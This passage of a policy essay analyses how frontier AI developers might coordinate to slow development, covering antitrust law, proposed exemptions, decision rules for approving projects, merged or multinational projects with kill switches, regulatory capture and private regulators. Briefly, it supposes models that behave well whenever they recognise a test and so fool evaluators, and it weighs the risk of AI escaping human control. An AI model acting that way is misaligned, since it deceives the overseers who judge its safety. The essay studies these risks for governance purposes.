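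Felstead shows that stronger promises carry more legal risk, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact among the developers carries the most risk. The notification, verification and penalties for cheating that would make it effective would also be proof in court that it exists.

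Safety may not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that a court might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but that a company's lawyers would hesitate to spend years finding out. A company that loses such a case has to pay three times the damages.

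Four consumers filed the first case on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. As evidence that both men knew the risk, they cite Amodei's statement that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

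The agreement alleged in the suit has not yet been proved, and companies may lawfully reach similar decisions on their own. But the suit exposes a difficulty with conditional promises. A public offer to slow down if others do, though a sensible way to start cooperation, is also the kind of evidence a plaintiff would look for.

Wording and design can reduce the antitrust risk. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, and that they could have proposed common safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, goes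 further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, so the law already protects them. His argument is plausible over the long run, since a catastrophe would end all output, but no court has yet accepted it for AI.

### Guidance or an exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners register with the government. The Act suits shared safety research better than pacing, because it generally doesn't cover restrictions on the research that partners do outside the venture.

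Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and has mentioned the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, this statement is a good model for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities but doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their release dates. Such guidance doesn't stop state prosecutors or private plaintiffs from suing, although courts may find it persuasive.

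Members of Congress have proposed exemptions that would explicitly cover delays. Robert Latta, a Republican from Ohio, offered the first in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Both would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development if the sole purpose is to reduce certain security risks, including loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. The companies would have to give written notice first, but would not need permission.

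| | House amendment | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission | Head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who must prove good faith and exclusive purpose | The companies | The companies |
| What else lets the government seek to stop the agreement | A finding that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | Proof that the agreement is likely to increase AI security risks overall |

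The Senate bill would better protect a pact against a hostile government, because officials would have to prove that the pact made AI more dangerous. But the risks listed in the bill include AI development by rival states that poses a threat, so an administration that fears losing to China could argue that any American slowdown increases that risk. Companies could also still face private suits, where they would have to show that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action served another purpose. Plaintiffs could argue that profit was such a purpose, because companies benefit when their rivals slow down.

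The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published endorsements of the Senate bill from Google and a group that shares security information among health organisations. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies were asking for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

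The case for an exemption is that fear of legal action can stop a useful agreement even if a court would eventually have approved it. Agencies can promise only that they themselves won't act against it. And if an agreement needs quick retaliation to hold together, its members can't wait years for a judge to decide whether they may sign it.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that the largest developers would use safety as cover for a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), who write as critics of monopoly, call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Smaller technology companies worry that an exemption would strengthen the biggest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question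 AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Cooperation on safety can even make products worse. European carmakers worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed a common safety standard.

Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance from the agencies to an exemption from Congress. Hardly any of the experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted an exemption, and their most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help. One panelist objected that officials lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

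Joint testing and shared warnings probably need no antitrust exemption. A binding limit on speed is different, because it restrains competition by design and guidance can't bind the people most likely to sue. If Congress does write an exemption, keeping the companies' notices secret, as both texts would, is a weakness because customers and smaller rivals could not see what the largest developers had agreed to limit. Publishing at least the scope and duration of each limit would make a cartel easier to spot and let every signatory see what the others had promised.

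### Reputation and the "race to the top"

Reputation can influence rivals without any agreement, so antitrust law hardly applies. Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on this idea, which he calls a race to the top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

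There is some evidence for the effect. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, but gave them narrower access. Customers may also reward developers for acting on principle. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic is racing on both capabilities and safety. It builds ever more capable systems to have the standing to lead on safety, and rivals respond to both. If the industry's best safety practice is still far from adequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade-off. Amodei partly agrees. He accepts that a leading company does more to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that a company that is behind can still raise those standards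 to some extent, which weakens the case for staying in front.

Mowshowitz also doubts that rivals can learn what attracts talent from what Anthropic's recruits say, because someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever it values. Amodei's account of his own recruits is also weak evidence of Anthropic's influence on rivals, because he sees which practices they copied but not what they would have done without Anthropic.

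Reputation works best for practices that are visible and easy to copy. A developer can publish a risk report without falling behind, but matching a slowdown is harder. In the first payoff table, a rival would prefer to match a slowdown only if staff and customers rewarded restraint with more than 22 points, nearly half of what a developer expects from joint pacing. Anthropic's retreat from its unilateral hard stop suggests that the reward was smaller than that even for the company with the most to gain from a good reputation. According to Atlas Daily, Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei now agrees at least that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

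## One decision-maker or several: mistakes, capture and concentrated power

Developers can keep every promise they make to one another and still build something dangerous because they have misjudged it. How often such mistakes do harm depends partly on how many people have to approve a project. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising evaluators who sometimes err. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Frontier AI is mostly a polyarchy today, because if one developer decides that a way of training models is too risky, its rivals are still free to try it.

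### Every approval or any approval

Suppose that two evaluators each approve a good project with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| One evaluator decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| Either can approve | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |

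Requiring one approval instead of both changes the outcome only when the evaluators disagree, which happens for 18 percent of good projects and 32 percent of bad ones. All these disputed projects are then accepted instead of rejected. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, requiring only one approval is therefore better exactly when the disputed projects do more good than harm in total.

If good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one brings a benefit of 1 while a bad one does harm *H*, the disputed projects are worth 0.18 − 0.32*H*. That is positive only if *H* is below about 0.56. If nine projects in ten are good, the cutoff rises to about 5. The next table gives the value of each rule per pair of projects, one good and one bad.

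| Harm from a bad project | Both must approve | One decides alone | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| 25 | −0.19 | −4.10 | −8.01 |

At a harm of 25, all three rules are worse than building nothing. More approvers would help, since each additional one stops four fifths of the remaining bad projects and only a tenth of the remaining good ones. Four approvers would be best, with a value of 0.62 per pair.

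This arithmetic favours strict approval for anything that could cause a catastrophe, but it assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If their verdicts have correlation *ρ*, both evaluators approve with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each one's chance of approving. At *ρ* = 0.5, joint approval lets through 12 percent of bad projects, three times as many as with independent errors. At *ρ* = 1, the second evaluator always agrees with the first, so all three rules give the same results.

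Evaluators of frontier AI probably share blind spots, because they use similar tests and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool them all. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 for bad projects and zero for good ones, a second approver rejects as many good projects as it would if all errors were independent but catches fewer bad ones, and joint approval is better only if *H* exceeds 1.125. Adding an evaluator with different methods is therefore more useful than adding another with the same tests.

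Evaluators may also change how strict they are. A firm in a polyarchy knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, and that nobody will check its decision. Sah and Stiglitz find that such firms set a higher bar than evaluators in a hierarchy do. In their worked example, this reverses the earlier result, and the polyarchy does better when bad projects outnumber good ones. But firms in that example can set the bar high enough to stop every bad project, so only good projects benefit from a second evaluation. No safety test for frontier AI is nearly that reliable, and a developer that bears only part of the harm it causes has less reason to raise its bar.

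An earlier version of the paper, from 1984, described the conditions that favour polyarchy as more plausible. That is reasonable for ordinary business ventures, where a bad product ruins one firm, but much less reasonable for a technology whose failures might kill the customers of every firm.

### A single central gate

A hierarchy checks each project at least twice, so a single regulator that decides alone is not one. Its results are exactly halfway between those of the other two rules, since 90 is the average of 81 and 99, and 20 is the average of 4 and 36. When evaluators are equally skilled, a single regulator is therefore never the best of the three. It would need some other advantage, such as lower cost, better staff or access to evidence from every developer.

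The improvement would have to be large. With a harm of 5, a central gate that passed 90 percent of good projects would have to pass less than 6 percent of bad ones to beat two ordinary evaluators who must both approve. A committee of three that decides by majority passes more good projects (97 percent) and fewer bad ones (10 percent) than a single evaluator. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse how large such committees should be and how much agreement they should require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that relying on a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually inefficient.

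How well a central regulator works also depends on who runs it. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system, partly because whoever is in charge has so much influence over appointments. Excellent leadership may therefore be followed by poor leadership, with no second regulator to make up for it.

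### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can start a project alone, the risk that someone starts a harmful one grows with the number of people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this holds even if everyone wants only the common good. In their model, each decision-maker's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is positive, so whether the project happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

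Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that five decision-makers consider a project whose true value is either −1 or +1. The model then gives these chances that the project goes ahead:

| Rule for the five | Harmful project (−1) | Beneficial project (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can start it | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
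| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Any one can veto it | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If an AI authority needed unanimous consent to let a developer proceed, its most pessimistic member could likewise block work that should go ahead.

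Decision-makers can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence, or by allowing for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic. If the values of possible projects centre on zero and vary as much as the errors do, each of four decision-makers should act only on an estimate above 1. They can also defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines.

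A vote among frontier developers would itself be biased towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those with the means would exclude them. Researchers who avoided frontier AI because they thought it too dangerous, for example, would have no say. Developers also stand to gain money and power, a further incentive to go ahead that the model leaves out.

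Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to conform, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to object to their whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had other strong pressures to conform. History can't settle the matter for AI, because no past mistake was bad enough to end civilisation. But a secretive central AI project would need people willing to expose its secrets, as Ellsberg exposed a government's.

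### What earlier international institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues studied how centralisation has worked in trade, the environment and arms control to see what it might do for AI. They wrote in 2020, so later events offer a partial test of their conclusions.

Central bodies have more power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no such central body, and its treaties have worked against one another. To protect the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this. A single body also saves money. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own secretariats and meetings, and poorer states and campaign groups struggle to keep up with them.

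AI governance has since spread across many bodies, as environmental governance did. The Global Partnership on AI began work in 2020, a series of international summits began in 2023, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. National and European rules have also multiplied. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) describe the result as overlapping and often contradictory. They blame lawmakers' habit of treating AI as a product in one law and as a platform in the next, but a central body could do the same just as easily.

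The main argument against central institutions is that they take too long to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

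The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to become law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Informal cooperation was faster. Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and by September 2024 Belfield could list a network of ten countries and the EU. But the network can't order any developer to stop, so we can infer little from its speed about how long a binding limit would take.

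Central bodies also face a choice between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its obligations so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The Council of Europe's AI treaty similarly exempts national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. The trade-off may be milder for pacing AI development than for climate change, because a strict agreement would need only the few states that host frontier developers, although those states also have the most to give up.

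When several institutions exist, governments can choose the one that suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from one UN agency to another and then to the World Trade Organization, although poorer countries objected. Weaker parties can use the same tactic. Campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and secured the Ottawa Treaty outside it, and opponents of autonomous weapons threatened to do the same. In 2023 the UN General Assembly took up autonomous weapons alongside the older talks. Forum shopping can get around a minority that blocks agreement, but it would not help with pacing AI development if that minority were the United States or China.

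Separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a centre. Regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, but this took decades, and in some forecasts the most dangerous phase of AI development lasts less than two years. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a good central body would be valuable, but a bad one could be worse than none because it would block something better. They expected institutions to remain fragmented for the time being, and so far they have been right.

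### Merging the developers

A more radical plan is to have only one developer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place allowed to train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Member states would forbid such training everywhere else and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would cover models trained with more than a twentieth of that compute. MAGIC would start by rebuilding existing capabilities with safer designs, and would go further only after proving these safe.

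In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts. MAGIC has nearly the opposite aim, since it would merge developers in order to slow down. Putting one body in charge of building AI therefore doesn't determine how fast it will build.

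The best argument for a merger is that its members would no longer have a reason to cut corners to beat one another, and the project would take into account losses that each of them now ignores. MAGIC could also stop work on a dangerous system before it was finished. Hausenloy and colleagues think auditing finished models is not enough, because a system might become dangerous during training.

A single project could also be more secure, because it has fewer systems to defend and can draw on government help. In 2024, Belfield noted, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or its own disloyal staff. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The example is less reassuring than they suggest,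 because spies inside the project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

### Why a merger might backfire

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines a merger of all developers in the United States and its allies. They tentatively conclude that the merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

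Competing developers check one another. They have the expertise to notice if a rival's model secretly serves one person or faction, and a reason to say so. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and the government it works with, and a small group with sole control of such systems might be able to stage a coup. Lawmakers could require a merged project to sell access and accept oversight, but a powerful project could get those rules reversed.

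Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that, if AI capability grew fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

A merger could also speed up rivals outside it. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to pause when the danger is greatest. But China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson add that a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to use its lead for a pause.

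Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race might provoke it. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may also be tempted to attack first. Since nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, each side could misjudge how close the other is. Fear of a disarming first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear is unfounded, and some analysts think such fears are exaggerated because countermeasures could defeat the strike.

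Finally, a single project has no other projects to catch its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest that MAGIC could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each set their own scientific direction, though this would weaken security somewhat. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that an American government project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo does.

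How people weigh these arguments depends heavily on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent. A merger could then reduce that risk by at most ten percentage points. If permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, raising its risk by more than ten points would outweigh even complete success. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, in which case a merger that only halved the danger would remove more than 37 points. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a higher risk of AI takeover could reverse their conclusion, and that they could also be wrong if governments can't regulate competing companies or keep several of them secure.

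Their comparison is fairer than many because it sets a merger against several regulated companies rather than an unchecked race. This also makes it optimistic about regulation, since an unregulated race is a realistic alternative in the United States of late 2026, where the president has rejected a slowdown. But the same government would probably run the merged project, so its attitude weakens the case for both a merger and regulated companies.

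### Who would control a multinational project

Several governments could watch one another inside a joint project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, tentatively favours such a project over both an American government project and regulated companies. The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began in 1964. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

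The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and all would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

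These safeguards are more concrete than most, but it isn't clear that they would work against the country they are meant to restrain. If any one of the nine founders could use a switch alone, a single founder's mistake could stop a beneficial project, which is the veto form of the unilateralist's curse. With the errors assumed earlier, this would happen 79 percent of the time. If the founders had to vote first, a government that seized the data centres might disable the switches before the vote was over. MacAskill is also unsure, and worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating power that well-regulated companies would spread more widely.

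A project with worldwide membership would be more legitimate but harder to create. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as one way to end a ban on frontier development, since the project could decide how to divide its effort between capability and safety. The project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and it might become more powerful than any of them if it succeeded.

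Some multinational projects could increase the number of developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build their own frontier models together, so that they need not depend on the United States or China. This would spread power more widely but add a competitor, which makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model. Both effects might be small at first. By the proposal's own figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. Abecassis and colleagues hope to compensate with talent and clever design, but accept that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

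### Capture by the companies

Even without a merger, a central authority may end up serving the companies it regulates, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The classic case is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to air routes between states from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airline in that time. David Sacks objects to the slowdown on similar grounds.

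Cihon and colleagues think centralisation could make capture easier by giving lobbyists a single target. They cite accusations that companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. AI companies would have a further advantage, because a central authority would depend on them for much of its information.

Capture can do two kinds of damage. An authority that shuts out new competitors leaves more power and profit with the existing developers. That is bad for customers and for democracy, though in Gan's model fewer competitors also means a slower race. An authority that goes easy on existing developers lets dangerous systems through, which defeats its purpose. A captured authority might well do both. A merger would not prevent this. MacAskill's project might hire Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and any company it hired would share in a legal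 monopoly.

Supporters of central rules reply that lawmakers can limit the harm to newcomers. Belfield would apply strict rules only to the largest training runs, where compliance would be a small fraction of the total cost. That would protect start-ups, but not the well-funded newcomers trying to reach the frontier, whom incumbents have most reason to fear. Lawmakers can also write laws that expire unless renewed, which gives critics a regular chance to remove rules that mainly protect incumbents, but also gives lobbyists a chance to remove rules that work.

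Leaving regulation to many separate bodies doesn't prevent capture. Large companies can afford to send representatives to every forum, as Cihon and colleagues note, while campaign groups cannot. Companies can also press governments for weaker rules by threatening to move elsewhere. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report industry warnings that the cost of complying with AI rules will drive development to less restrictive places. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The delay doesn't prove capture, since technical standards were also late. But a common international rule would make the threat to move less effective.

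The harm a captured regulator does also depends on whether it adds a check or replaces one. Suppose a developer would approve 20 percent of bad projects and a captured regulator would approve 60 percent. If a project needs approval from both and their errors are independent, only 12 percent of bad projects pass, so even this regulator makes the public safer. If the regulator alone decides, 60 percent pass. Capture is therefore a weaker objection to requiring an extra approval than to a law that makes the regulator's approval final and shields the developer from courts and other inspectors. An extra approval can also do harm if developers take less care because they expect the regulator to catch their mistakes. In this example, the benefit disappears once the developer approves 33 percent of bad projects instead of 20 percent.

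## Central rules with distributed checking

A government that wants extra checks on developers can set a rule centrally and let several separate bodies monitor whether developers follow it, rather than relying on one large agency. Political scientists have studied such arrangements since the 1960s under the name polycentric governance, in which several partly independent decision-making centres work under shared rules.

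### What worked for fisheries and aquifers

The idea began with American cities. In 1961 many reformers wanted to merge the dozens of towns, counties and special districts that served each metropolitan area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that separate bodies could work well together if they signed contracts, took account of one another's plans and had courts to settle disputes. Elinor Ostrom then studied police forces and found that small departments patrolled the streets at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale, so the best size depended on the function.

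Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about resources that many people share and can use up. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey had fought over the best sites. They agreed to list every site, draw lots each September and move one site along each day. A fisher who took somebody else's site would soon meet the person whose turn it was, so the rule took almost no effort to monitor. In the West Basin near Los Angeles, cities and companies pumped so much groundwater that seawater began to seep in. They negotiated cuts, a court made the cuts binding, and a watermaster reported every user's pumping to all the others.

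Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lived arrangements tended to share, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists. Frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly met: the leading developers are few and well known, but nobody knows how much danger is tolerable |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Hard to meet, because capabilities change within months |
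| People affected by the rules help to change them | Not met: a few companies and governments decide, while a catastrophe would affect everybody |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly met: evaluators work inside some companies, but the companies choose them |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Partly met: some governments can impose fines, but a first serious breach may be irreversible |
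| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met: courts take months or years |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | In doubt: antitrust law may forbid a pact to slow down |
| Several layers, each inside a larger one | Partly met: companies answer to states, but no authority stands above the United States and China |

*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) applies the same conditions to negative commons, in which people share something harmful. The danger from frontier AI is closer to a negative commons than to a fishery. Fishers who take too much see their own catches shrink, but a developer that adds to the danger may see no change in its results until something goes badly wrong.

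Ostrom's villagers also expected their children to use the same pasture, so a good reputation mattered more to them than one season's gain. A developer that expects the decisive stage to last 18 months has less reason to protect its reputation. A village that chose a bad rule ruined one pasture, and its neighbours could learn from the mistake. Polycentric governance relies on this kind of trial and error, which works only while failures stay local.

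A limit on how fast the frontier moves is better set centrally, because one reckless project can endanger all the rest and the limit therefore has to bind every leading developer. Looking for breaches is better shared among several inspectors. If one inspector has a 10 percent chance of finding a breach in a given month, three working independently have a 27 percent chance. But if each also raises a false alarm in 2 percent of months, at least one of them will do so in about 6 percent. Any inspector should therefore be able to raise an alarm, but a single body should confirm the breach before a rival developer restarts its own programme in response.

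### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose to make checking a business. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They start from two weaknesses of current regulation. Legislatures are too slow to write technical requirements for AI, and the industry bodies that can write them don't answer to voters. Their scheme has four steps:

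1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements and collect fines.
4. It audits the private regulators and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

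Several regulators compete for customers, so each has a reason to invent cheaper and better methods. Developers can switch regulators and are supposed to choose on cost and efficiency alone, since every regulator has to achieve the same public outcome to keep its licence.

Hadfield and Clark give an example for frontier models, where the desired outcome is that a model should not help anyone build biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts decides which testing companies deserve a licence, at first under the broad principle that they must give "high confidence" that the latest forms of attack can't get dangerous help out of a model. The group then often re-examines the licensed companies and makes the standard more precise as it learns.

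Regulators might compete on leniency, since a developer pays its regulator and can replace a strict one with a lax one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two cases in which governments delegated checking and then failed to supervise it. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors, misjudged risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. American aviation officials had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

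How the government pays private regulators can make this better or worse. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this with a model in which developers see how hard a regulator works before deciding how safe to be. In a simplified version, careful inspection costs the regulator 1 unit per developer, while careless inspection costs nothing and finds nothing. Developers behave safely only under a careful regulator. The government pays 2 units and later discovers three quarters of the cases that a careless regulator missed.

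| How the government pays | A careful regulator earns | A careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to every regulator | 1 | 2 |
| 2 for catching an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| 2 to every regulator, unless it missed unsafe conduct | 1 | 0.5 |

A bounty for catching unsafe developers undermines itself, because a regulator that is good enough to deter them catches nobody and goes unpaid. Bova and colleagues recommend the third scheme, which they call vigilant incentives, because it rewards deterrence. With these numbers, it works only if the government discovers more than half of what careless regulators miss. A government that can't assess developers itself must therefore still be able to assess the regulators.

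That is feasible for cars, because officials can count accidents, but much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened. Until one happens, a regulator with useless methods has the same record as a regulator with excellent ones. The experts in Hadfield and Clark's example would assess danger directly, which is the task that makes a cap on risk so hard to run. They could get some evidence by testing the regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments attack a private regulator's procedures to see whether they hold. Officials could also give the regulator models with hidden faults and count how many of the faults it finds.

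There may also be too few frontier developers to support a market in regulation. Bova and colleagues model 50 regulators and 50 developers, whereas international rules might cover only five to ten developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. A regulator with three customers would lose a third of its income if it drove one away.

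They argue that this approach could work internationally without countries agreeing on standards. Each government would license the private regulators that meet its own goals, and a developer could gain access to several countries through one regulator. This suits harms that fall on a model's users, such as biased facial recognition, but not dangers that cross borders, because a country with strict licences would still be exposed to models from a country with lax ones.

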